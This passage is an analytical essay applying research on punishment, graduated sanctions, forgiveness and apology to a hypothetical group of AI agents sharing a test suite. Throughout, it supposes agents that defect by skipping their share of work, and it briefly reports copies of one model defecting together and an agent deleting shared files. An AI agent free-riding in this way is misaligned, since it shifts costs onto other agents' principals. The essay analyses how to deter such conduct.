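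Boyd, Gintis and Bowles proposed a third solution in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010). In their model, players signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others have signalled too, so no one bears the whole burden alone. They also assume that the total burden of punishing a defector is smaller when more people take part, as when a crowd confronts a thief.

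Coordination can help even without that assumption. Suppose B, C and D each promise to contribute a third of the 5 minutes, on condition that the other two do the same. C then has no incentive to free-ride, because if it backs out, nobody contributes and A goes on defecting, so C would lose 8 minutes an hour to save 1.67 minutes once. However, one unresponsive agent can block this arrangement. Requiring only two promises would solve that problem, but then each agent would prefer to be the one left out.

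Software agents could probably make conditional promises more easily than people, because a shared program could collect the promises and carry out the penalty only once it has enough. But if B, C and D all run on the same model, their three promises may all come from the same misreading of the log.

### How punishment can preserve a harmful norm

None of these solutions depends on whether the norm is worth keeping. Boyd and Richerson proved this in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, which models strategies that follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and punish anyone who fails to punish. If the penalties are large enough, such strategies can be stable whatever the rule requires, even if following it harms every member and benefits nobody.

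For example, suppose the four agents have a rule that each must write an hourly status report that takes 5 minutes and that nobody reads. Each agent spends 1 minute to take 3 minutes from any agent that skips its report, and does the same to any agent that fails to punish. If A skips its report, it saves 5 minutes and loses 9. If D declines to punish A, it saves 1 minute and loses at least 6 to B and C. No agent can gain by stopping alone, whatever the reports are worth, so the group goes on wasting 20 minutes an hour.

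An agent that joins such a group would see full compliance and prompt penalties, just as it would in a group with a useful norm. So it should check that a rule does some good before helping to enforce it. This is easy to check in the test-suite case, because every minute an agent gives saves the group 1.6 minutes.

### Punishing the cooperators

So far we have assumed that agents punish only defectors, but people sometimes punish others too. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the game in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The payoffs were the same as in the test-suite example, and taking 3 from another player cost the punisher 1. In every city, some players punished people who had given as much as they had or more (antisocial punishment). In some cities, they punished these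 people about as harshly as free-riders.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When punishment was possible, players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no significant difference to contributions. These results seriously challenged the earlier findings, because most previous experiments had taken place in the United States and Western Europe, where antisocial punishment was rare.

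Revenge seems to explain some of this antisocial punishment. Across the cities as a whole, players punished cooperators more after being punished themselves. They couldn't see who had punished them, but they may have guessed that it was a high contributor. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that punishment benefits only groups that also have strong norms of cooperation.

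That conclusion answers part of the objection, since a group with a settled norm already agrees that its members should comply. The players in these experiments were strangers with no prior agreement. Punishment may therefore be better at protecting an existing norm than at creating one, although it seems to have done both in Boston and Melbourne. A group of agents can also block much antisocial punishment by rejecting any penalty on an agent whose log shows the full 20 minutes.

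### Retaliation against the punisher

In the experiments described so far, punished players had no direct way to retaliate against whoever had punished them. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage that let them punish back, and they did so for about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups in which nobody could punish.

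The test-suite example shows a possible reason. Suppose B spends 5 minutes punishing A, and A then spends 2 minutes to take 6 from B. B has now lost 11 minutes, more than the 8 it will regain in the next hour. If B expects this, it has a stronger reason to leave the punishing to C. If B also answers A's retaliation, the two may enter a retaliation spiral in which each loses more than the original defection was worth.

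Hiding the punisher's identity would make direct retaliation harder, but the evidence on revenge suggests that some defectors would then attack whoever had contributed most. It is probably better for several agents to impose the penalty openly and together, under a rule that forbids any response except an appeal. The rule would let A contest the penalty but not retaliate against B to deter other agents from punishing.

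### Do winners punish?

In 2008, Dreber, Rand and colleagues published another challenge, *Winners don't punish*. They had 104 people play repeated games in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round each time. Players could cooperate, which cost them 1 and gave the partner 2 or 3, or defect, which took 1 from the partner. In some sessions they could also punish, which cost 1 and took 4 from the partner.

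The option to punish raised the share of cooperative moves from 21% to 52% when cooperation gave the partner 2, and from 43% to 60% when it gave 3. But it did not significantly change average earnings, and the players who punished most tended to earn least. In the sessions with the smaller benefit, none of the five highest earners ever punished. The most successful players usually responded to a defection by defecting. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, also found no additional benefit from punishment in pairs. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and punishment sometimes made them retaliate.

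*When Punishment Pays* replies that these results do not carry over to larger groups. In a pair, a player who stops cooperating hurts only the defector, so there is little need for a separate penalty. In a group, withholding a contribution also hurts the members who complied, while a targeted penalty spares them. Players in *Winners don't punish* also could not cooperate in any round in which they punished, whereas B can maintain the suite and penalize A in the same hour.

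Both sides may be right about different situations. An agent with a single partner can simply stop cooperating until the partner does its share. An agent in a group of four has more reason to use a targeted penalty, but it still has to consider whether the benefit to the group will make up for the losses from imposing it.

### When the group ends up better off

Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups recovered the cost of punishment within a few rounds, but in many other short experiments punishment left earnings unchanged or lower. Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that the games were too short, so in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008) they kept groups together for 50 rounds. Punishment then raised both contributions and earnings. It is expensive early on, when there are defectors to discipline, but costs little once nearly everyone complies.

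Engelmann and Nikiforakis object that the 50-round experiment limited how players could punish. People who work together for a long time can usually take revenge. Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran a long game that allowed retaliation and found no such gain in earnings. A long horizon therefore helps only if the group can control disputes over penalties.

The broadest evidence comes from *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay and Rand, 2025), which varied 14 features of the game at once, in 360 combinations, with 7,100 participants. Most earlier experiments had compared only a few versions of the game. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% loss. The features also interacted. For instance, how much a longer game helped depended on whether the players could communicate.

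So punishment can usually keep people contributing, at least where they don't use it against cooperators or for revenge. Whether it leaves them better off depends on the setting, and this was still hard to predict after 25 years of separate experiments. Statistical models trained on the new data predicted the results of further experiments better than experts did. A developer who wants to know whether penalties would help a particular group of agents should therefore test them in that group's setting, and measure how much time the agents' principals save as well as how often the agents comply.

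### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

Francesco Guala doubts that people rely much on costly punishment in ordinary life. In *Reciprocity* (2012), he accepts that people will pay to punish strangers in experiments, but argues that anthropologists have recorded few cases of costly punishment by individuals in small societies. These societies control defectors mostly through gossip, ridicule and ostracism, which require little of each participant, or through penalties that the group agrees on.

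The Turkana, who sanction one another over raids, are a partial counterexample to Guala's view. The Dutch participants who confronted offenders are another, because confrontation can be unpleasant and sometimes risky. But they gossiped more often than they confronted, as Guala would expect.

One of Fehr and Gächter's own examples fits his account well. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities boycotted cinemas and shops to isolate supporters of a rival union, and expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. These penalties were severe, but the burden of imposing them was spread over a whole community. B, C and D could similarly all put A's jobs at the back of the test queue, which would take each of them almost no effort.

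## How severe should a sanction be?

A penalty can be as mild as moving A's jobs to the back of the test queue for an hour or as harsh as locking A out for a month. B's detector catches 90% of defections and wrongly flags 5% of compliant hours, so defecting raises A's chance of a penalty by 85 percentage points. Since A gains 12 minutes by defecting, the penalty must exceed 12 ÷ 0.85, or about 14 minutes, to deter it. The 15 minutes that A loses when the others spend 5 are just enough. This calculation sets no upper limit, and a 100-minute penalty would leave more margin, but many of the communities that have shared a resource for centuries start with very small penalties.

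### Ostrom's design principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such communities, including Swiss and Japanese villages with common pastures and forests, and Spanish and Philippine farmers with common canals. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, found that their particular rules differed widely but that the long-lived systems shared eight design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
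2. The rules suit local conditions, and what members take is in line with what they contribute.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Users, or officials who answer to them, impose graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
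7. Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, small organisations handle local matters inside bigger ones.

Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary.

Mild sanctions depend on several other conditions, above all monitoring. If B's detector caught only 30% of defections, the penalty would have to exceed 48 minutes to deter A. Mild sanctions also depend on easy ways to settle disputes, because even simple rules are ambiguous. If each irrigator must send one person for a day to clean the canals, it may be unclear whether a nine-year-old counts or whether four hours is a day. Unless someone can settle such questions, members who meant to comply may come to see even a small fine as unfair. Finally, users need a say in the rules. Ostrom (2000) warns in *Reformulating the Commons* that people who think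 a system burdens them more than it benefits them, and who cannot propose changes, may start to cheat.

### Small fines in Japan and Spain

Ostrom, drawing on Margaret McKean's work, describes the Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, which closed their common land except on set days. Most villages hired "detectives" who patrolled the land on horseback in pairs. A detective who caught an occasional offender could demand some cash and sake for himself. The village also took the illegal harvest, and the offender had to pay a fine to get his tools and horse back. Fines ranged from very low to very high, depending on the gravity of the offence and the offender's willingness to make amends, and the most severe sanctions were ostracism and banishment.

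One detective in Hirano found thirty intruders at once, including heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetables before the official opening day because they thought the headman had set the date too late and they would lose their crops. The village still fined them, but had them pay it as a donation to the school. Their act was closer to open dissent than to ordinary theft, and the penalty upheld the rule without treating them as thieves.

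In Castellón, an irrigation district of about 1,000 households in eastern Spain, officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. The rules allowed high fines, but people paid a few pennies at most. Two-thirds of the offenders in a year appear in the fine book only once, and 12% of the rest appear more than five times. Ostrom estimates that irrigators had about 25,000 chances a year to steal water, against 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers passed up about 97% of their chances. These records show that small fines can coexist with very high compliance, but not that they caused it, because there is no similar district with harsh fines to compare.

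In the Japanese villages, offenders did not profit even when the fine was low, because they also lost what they had taken. The test-suite group could do the same by having A make up the missing 20 minutes on top of its normal share. A would spend 20 minutes and get 8 back, losing the 12 it had gained, while B, C and D would each recover their 8. A further fine of just over 2 minutes would bring the total to the 14 needed for deterrence. Restitution also does less damage than a penalty when the group has made a mistake, because the innocent agent loses 12 minutes but the others together gain 24.

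### Why start mildly?

Ostrom explains the small fines by what an offender learns from being caught. Most users comply as long as they believe that most others do. Someone caught giving in to temptation learns that others in the same position would probably be caught too, which is a reason to go back to complying. The size of the fine adds little to that lesson. A large fine on someone who faced an unusual emergency may make that person resentful and less willing to comply. A monitor who might one day be in the same trouble also has a reason to be lenient.

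The severity of a sanction may also affect how common other members believe defection is. van der Weele (2012), in *The signaling power of sanctions in social dilemmas*, models a population of egoists and conditional cooperators in which only the authority knows how many egoists there are. Low sanctions can be best because they signal that egoists are few, which encourages the conditional cooperators to cooperate. This argument is weaker for agents that share a log, since they can count the defections themselves, but it might apply to a newcomer that has seen only the rules.

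Iwasa and Lee (2013) give a different explanation in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. People in their model differ in how strongly they respond to gains and losses, and monitors sometimes report a cooperator as a defector. A harsher penalty deters more people but also does more damage when a report is false, so it is worth using only against offences that do enough harm.

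The test-suite group shows why both assumptions matter. Suppose that in 95 of 100 hours of work, a 15-minute penalty deters the agent at work. In the other 5, a stubborn agent is at work, and only a 45-minute penalty deters it. The detector has its usual error rates, and punishers spend a third of what the target loses.

| | 15-minute penalty | 45-minute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Defections | 5 | 0 |
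| Penalties on defectors | 4.5 | 0 |
| Penalties on compliant agents | 4.75 | 5 |
| Minutes lost through penalties, both sides | 185 | 300 |
| Minutes the group loses through defection | 60 | 0 |
| Total loss | 245 | 300 |

The mild penalty is better here even though it never deters the stubborn agents. The harsh penalty would be better if each defection lost the group more than 23 minutes instead of 12 and agents were no more tempted to defect. If the detector raised no false alarms, the harsh penalty would waste no time, because no agent would incur it. If a 15-minute penalty deterred every agent, a harsher one would be unnecessary.

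A group with a permanent log can do better than either flat penalty by reserving the 45-minute penalty for repeat offenders. Over ten hours, an agent that always complies has a 9% chance of two or more false alarms and a 1% chance of three or more. An agent that defects every hour will almost certainly set off at least three alarms. The number of alarms therefore distinguishes the two agents well, provided that false alarms are independent, which they would not be if a broken clock on A's server produced ten in a row.

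### Tests in the laboratory and the field

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had people draw on a shared resource when they could only talk, only sanction one another, or talk once and then sanction. Sanctions alone did little good after accounting for what players paid to impose them, while groups that talked and then chose their own sanctions came close to the best possible result. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems*, a 2010 report on a later experiment that Ostrom helped to run, describes a similar result. Participants moved figures around a screen to harvest tokens that could run out, and talking improved the harvest but costly fines did not.

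In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) compared rising penalties with flat ones, which neither of the other experiments did. In their laboratory game, graduated sanctions, which depended on a player's history of breaking the rules, sustained cooperation better than strict sanctions in the long term. They found only partial support for the idea that sanctions work better when a group has chosen them itself.

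The field evidence is broader but less exact. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, coded 77 cases as successes or failures where the original studies contained enough information. Readers can use their counts to calculate how often groups succeeded with and without each principle.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
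|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Monitors who answer to the users | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| A say in the rules | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |

Graduated sanctions are associated with success, but less closely than accountable monitors are, so a group that could adopt only one should probably start with the monitors. Having graduated penalties on paper isn't enough. Cox and colleagues cite three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had them, but only the successful one applied them strictly. They also cite Frances Cleaver's account of water management in Zimbabwe, where villagers made little use of sanctions and preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement.

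The main contrary evidence comes from Europe. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examines the written rules of 24 Dutch, English and Spanish commons that each lasted at least 180 years. Commoners who could govern themselves used fewer sanctions, and they reserved graduated ones mainly for immediate threats to the resource. This seriously challenges the idea that every durable group needs a scale of penalties. But the archives preserve formal rules, not informal warnings, and practice can depart far from the rules. In Castellón, the regulations permitted heavy fines while officials collected pennies. The detectives' sake would not necessarily appear in a rulebook either.

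### One cheap defection each

One objection to a mild first step is that it lets every agent defect once with little penalty. Suppose a first breach brings only a notice, and the four agents each skip one hour in turn. Each gains 12 minutes from its own breach and loses 8 minutes from each of the other three, so each ends up 12 minutes worse off.

A long record weakens this temptation, because an agent that uses up its notice on a deliberate defection no longer has it for an honest mistake. In the test-suite group, a false alarm is more likely than not within 14 hours, and the agent will then lose 15 minutes instead of nothing. A selfish agent that expects to stay for weeks therefore gains little by wasting its first notice.

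The objection holds when an agent can escape its record or is about to leave the group. If A can return under a new name every hour, it stays on the first step. A principal with one agent in each of 50 such groups could have every agent defect once and collect 600 minutes, without any group seeing a repeat offender. Records should therefore follow the principal as well as the agent.

Graduated sanctions may not be enough when a single breach does harm that nobody can repair, such as deleting the only copy of another team's file. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, one person who broke a dike could have ruined the others. Every adult man therefore patrolled the dikes each night until the emergency was over, because the village did not rely on graduated fines to prevent a breach. The equivalent for agents is to block the deletion in advance by withholding permission.

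A small fine can also fail because people treat it as the price of breaking an obligation. Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine is a Price*, studied day-care centres where a teacher had to stay after closing time when parents were late. More parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, and lateness did not fall again after the fine was removed. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015), in *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?*, found that punishment could reduce cooperation in a laboratory game of gifts and returns, but not when the punishment was more powerful.

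These results are evidence against small penalties more than against mild first steps in general. If A can skip a 12-minute contribution for a 3-minute penalty, it will sensibly skip every time. A question or a notice sets no such penalty, and restitution sets one large enough that A gains nothing by skipping.

### Three copies punish the same breach

Even a moderate penalty becomes severe when several agents impose it separately. Suppose B, C and D run on the same model, read the same log and each decide to spend 5 minutes punishing A. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they take 45 minutes from A, which gained 12 by defecting. A ends the hour at −1 minute instead of 44. The four agents lose 60 minutes in total to the punishment, compared with the 12 the group lost to the defection. If the alarm was false, A did its job and still ends at −13 minutes instead of 32.

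People can make this mistake too, but their reactions vary, and some will wait for others to act. Copies of one model are more likely to act at the same time and for the same reason, as Anthropic's agents did when they all defected together.

Letting each copy decide at random whether to punish is a poor remedy. If each of the three copies punishes with probability one-third, A faces one penalty on average, but it escapes punishment 30% of the time and faces two or three penalties 26% of the time. It is better to limit the group's total penalty for each breach, to 5 minutes for example, and to keep one shared case file. The first agent to open the file handles the case, and the others may add evidence but not penalties. The log must accept only one file per breach, because three copies that check at the same instant would all find that nobody had acted yet.

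Alternatively, the group can appoint one agent to decide the sanction. In an experiment by Fehr and colleagues, people could move between groups with different institutions, and punishment of cooperators almost disappeared in groups with an elected judge. A single judge also keeps the group from accidentally punishing the same breach more than once. If the agents are all copies of one model, they should choose a judge that runs on a different model.

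### A ladder for agents

AI agents could apply the principle of graduated sanctions as a ladder of five steps. The table shows these steps for the test-suite group. The first probability holds if every real breach is a defection, and the second holds if innocent breaches are as common as defections. Both use the same error rates as before. An explanation counts only if A can back it up.

| Step | What happens | Evidence required | Probability of defection |
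|---|---|---|---|
| Query | B asks A what happened and requests records | One alarm | 49% / 33% |
| Notice | The group records the breach and asks A to make up the 20 minutes | The alarm, and no explanation that checks out | 90% / 82% |
| Reduced trust | The others verify A's work before relying on it | A second, independent check as well | 99% / 90% |
| Limited access | A's jobs go to the back of the queue | The same proof for a second breach, after a notice | Higher, if the causes are independent |
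| Suspension | A cannot use the suite until a human has reviewed the case | Further proven breaches under limited access, and logs that the reviewer can inspect | Higher still, on the same condition |

B needs only one alarm to justify a query, because a query is not a punishment. From the notice on, A can lose something, so the group needs good evidence at every step. The later steps are harsher because A has kept breaking the norm after the group told it to stop. These steps are consistent with the advice of Grechenig and colleagues, who opposed milder punishment on weaker evidence.

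If innocent breaches are common, there is still a 10% chance that A did not defect, even after two independent checks and an unsupported explanation. Repeated breaches are stronger evidence of defection only when their causes are unrelated. An agent whose principal has forbidden it to contribute will fail to contribute every hour, and may receive every sanction up to the most severe without ever defecting. So before the group limits A's access, it should ask A's principal whether A is following orders.

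An agent need not always start with the mildest sanction. If A is deleting shared files, the others should suspend its access at once and investigate afterwards, because waiting could do more harm than a mistaken suspension that they can soon reverse. The suspension is a precaution and should end as soon as A shows that the deletions were an error and have stopped.

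## When should an agent forgive?

A group that sanctions defectors also has to decide when to resume normal dealings with them. If it waits too long, everyone loses the benefits of cooperation, perhaps because of a mere mistake. If it forgives too readily, defection pays. Game theorists have studied this choice mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect. These are the usual payoffs to a player for one round:

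| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
| Player defects | *T* = 5 | *P* = 1 |

Whatever the partner does, a player gets more in that round by defecting, but two defectors get 1 each and two cooperators get 3.

### How one error starts a retaliation spiral

The best-known strategy for this game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport suggested it, and it won both computer tournaments that made Axelrod's *The evolution of cooperation* (1984) famous. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-analysed tournament data and found that this success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and how the winner was chosen.

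Tit for tat also copes badly with errors. Suppose A and B both use it, and A defects by mistake in round 2:

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates, copying B | defects, copying A | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects, copying B | cooperates, copying A | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates, copying B | defects, copying A | 0, 5 |

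Both now average 2.5 points instead of 3, and the pattern continues until someone makes another error. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, both cooperate again. If the other player defects by mistake, both defect until another error makes them alternate again.

Rarer errors delay the decline in the players' scores but don't change their long-run average. If each player errs with a small probability *e* per round, the pair leaves mutual cooperation with probability about 2*e*, because either player's error is enough, and it leaves mutual defection at the same rate. It also leaves alternation with probability 2*e*, but half of those exits lead to cooperation and half to defection. These flows balance only if the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half alternating. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25 points, the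 same as if both chose every move by tossing a coin.

### How much forgiveness can an agent afford?

One remedy is generous tit for tat, which always cooperates after the partner cooperates and also cooperates after a defection with some fixed probability *q*. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied it in 1992. The highest safe value of *q* is the smaller of

1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*).

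The first limit makes an occasional defection unprofitable. If A defects once against a cooperating B and then cooperates again, A gains *T* − *R* = 2 points. In the next round B retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and if it does, A loses *R* − *S* = 3 points. A gains nothing on average if 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most 1/3.

The second limit makes constant defection unprofitable. If A always defects, B cooperates with probability *q* in each round, and A averages 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* points. This is no more than the 3 points A would average by cooperating, as long as *q* is at most 1/2. The first limit is lower, at 1/3, so B should forgive one defection in three on average.

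If both players do this, a mistaken defection leads to two retaliatory defections on average, and a third of mistakes lead to none. About 13% still set off five or more.

When cooperating takes *c* from a player and gives the partner *b*, both limits equal 1 − *c*/*b*. If a code review takes one agent 10 minutes and saves the other 30, each can forgive up to two in three missed reviews. Agents can therefore forgive more often when cooperation is more valuable. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) likewise finds that forgiveness does well under noise but that others exploit it when cooperation is worth little or when exploiters dominate the population. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation of 100 competing strategies, strategies that almost always defected spread first, then a strategy close to tit for tat displaced them, and finally the generous version took over.

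The formula assumes that B sees every move correctly and that the game goes on indefinitely. With the usual payoffs and the detector from the test-suite example, a defection raises the chance of an alarm by only 85 percentage points, and the safe rate of forgiveness drops from 33% to 22%. So poor monitoring makes forgiveness more necessary but reduces how often B can safely forgive. If B's monitoring is perfect but there is only a 90% chance of another round, the safe rate is 26%. If that chance is below two-thirds, B cannot safely forgive at all.

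The four-agent group has even less room for random forgiveness. Agent A gains 12 minutes by defecting, and a 15-minute penalty with that detector deters it only if the group forgives no more than 6% of alarms. But a targeted penalty that A accepts doesn't start a spiral, so the group has less need to forgive at random.

### Strategies that repair errors

Players can make two kinds of error. In an implementation error, A means to cooperate but defects. In a perception error, A cooperates but B believes A defected. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) compares strategies that handle these errors differently.

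Contrite tit for tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, tracks each player's standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. The strategy cooperates unless its own standing is good and its partner's is bad, so a player that has defected by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without defecting again.

Win-stay, lose-shift keeps its last move after a good result (5 or 3 points) and changes it after a bad one (1 or 0). It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

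Here C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, with A's move first. A again defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | Tit for tat | Contrite tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

Both alternatives restore cooperation by round 4, but they divide the loss differently. Contrition compensates the injured player, B, so each player gets 5 points over rounds 2 and 3. With win-stay, lose-shift, A gets 6 points over the same rounds, as much as if nothing had gone wrong, and B gets 1.

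Contrite tit for tat fails when a player misreads the other's move. If B mistakes A's cooperation for a defection, B retaliates and considers the retaliation justified. A sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn, and the two take turns retaliating as tit-for-tat players do. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from this error as well.

| Strategy | Repairs implementation errors | Repairs perception errors |
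|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | No | No |
| Generous tit for tat | Yes, after a random delay | Yes, after a random delay |
| Contrite tit for tat | Yes | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes | Yes |

Win-stay, lose-shift has a serious weakness, though. It cooperates every second round against a partner that always defects, so the defector averages 3 points, as much as each player earns when both cooperate, while the player using the strategy averages 0.5. It also keeps defecting against a partner that never retaliates. Boerlijst and colleagues show that it is stable only if *T* + *wP* is less than *R* + *wR*, where *w* is the probability of another round, and this never holds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Agents that edit the same files often take turns, and according to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, when players take turns and sometimes err, every stable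 cooperative strategy that remembers only the last round has to forgive at random.

An agent that remembers more rounds can follow more careful rules. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a strategy that uses the last three rounds. It keeps cooperating as long as both players do, accepts punishment for its own mistake, punishes a partner's defection once, and takes any chance to escape mutual defection. In all other cases it defects.

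For AI agents, a false alarm is a perception error, so contrition alone won't prevent spirals of retaliation between agents that keep private records. A shared log helps because A can see that the log lists it as a defector. A can then contest the entry or make up the missing time, and it will understand why B has retaliated.

### How people forgive when moves go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's move. Players knew how often this happened, and they saw their partner's final move but not the intended one. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. The table shows how they played when cooperation gave the partner four times what it cost the player.

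| Chance of a reversed move | Cooperative moves | Cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

In Fudenberg's experiment, people were more forgiving when a defection might have been an accident, and many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. But in the experiment by Grechenig and colleagues, unreliable information made people punish more. One likely reason is that Fudenberg's players could follow one partner from round to round and wait for a second defection, while Grechenig's could not track individuals.

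Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how much each strategy would earn per game against that mix, with one move in eight reversed. The strategy "Grim" cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Best strategy in use | Its earnings | Tit for tat | Grim | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Always defect | 3.73 | 2.40 | 3.02 | 3.73 |
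| 2 | Grim, but only after two bad rounds in a row | 9.03 | 8.71 | 8.40 | 8.53 |
| 2.5 | Defect twice after two defections in a row | 14.72 | 14.64 | 12.33 | 11.33 |
| 4 | Tit for two tats: defect once after two defections in a row | 29.67 | 29.01 | 23.99 | 21.04 |

When cooperation was worth little, it was best to defect. In the other games, the best strategies all overlooked a single defection, but tit for tat came within 4% of their earnings, so overlooking the first defection helped only a little. Never forgiving reduced earnings much more, at least when cooperation was valuable. Grim earned 16% less than the best strategy at a ratio of 2.5 and 19% less at a ratio of 4. According to FORRT, which tracks replications, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016.

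### Forgiveness after repair

These players had to guess at their partner's intentions because they couldn't talk. AI agents usually can, so B can make forgiveness depend on what A does to repair the breach. Suppose A gave nothing to the test suite because it misread the schedule. A full repair would have three parts:

- an explanation that B can check, such as the outdated schedule that A was using
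- restitution, in the form of the missing 20 minutes
- a changed policy, such as reading the schedule from the shared repository from now on.

Restitution makes up for the loss but doesn't stop A from defecting again. A changed policy can, but if A keeps its 12-minute gain, other agents may learn that they can benefit from defecting once. B can use A's explanation to work out which change to ask for. For example, if A was following orders, only its principal can change the policy.

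Unconditional forgiveness means resuming cooperation without asking for repair. It makes sense when the breach is too small to be worth discussing, and it is needed when the accused agent, A, is innocent. After a false alarm, A has nothing to explain or change. If B insists on repair and A insists on an apology for the accusation, they stay stuck until one of them resumes cooperation. A sensible rule is therefore to ask for repair by default, but sometimes forgive without it when the evidence is disputed.

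### What is an apology worth if it costs nothing?

A language model can write a moving apology in seconds, whether or not the agent will defect again. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) models how the effect of apologies depends on the compensation that comes with them. Players in the simulations agree to cooperate over many rounds, sometimes defect by mistake, and can apologise by compensating their partner. If the compensation is less than what a player gives up by cooperating, strategies that repeatedly defect and apologise take over. If it is more, sincere apologisers do best, unless the compensation is so high that revenge does better. An apology without compensation has much the same effect as forgiveness without any apology.

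In the test-suite group, an apology must therefore take A more than the 12 minutes it gains by defecting. Making up the missing contribution takes exactly 12 minutes, so A needs to add only a little more work to ensure that it would lose time by repeatedly defecting and apologizing.

Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) explain in *When It's Good to Feel Bad* that the same penalty for apologising can deter a repeat defector without deterring an honest agent. In their model, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points a round, mutual defection gives 1, and a lone defector gets 3. Without an apology, the injured partner defects for good. If there is always a 95% chance of another round, 19 more rounds follow on average. An apology then gains a sincere player about 19 points, ignoring later errors. It gains a faker only about 2, because the faker defects in the next round and has to apologise again.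 With a penalty between those two figures, only the sincere player gains by apologising. No such penalty exists when the relationship is nearly over.

Field evidence also favours costly apologies. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had arrived late. Riders who got no apology spent 5–10% less afterwards than they otherwise would have. An apology in words alone had little effect and sometimes made matters worse, while one with a $5 coupon increased later spending by more than the coupon cost. Repeated apologies after further late trips backfired. Halperin and colleagues suggest that people treat an apology as a promise to do better. They describe a contract in which the customer stays after an apology but leaves at once if the failure recurs, terms that only a firm expecting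 to improve should accept.

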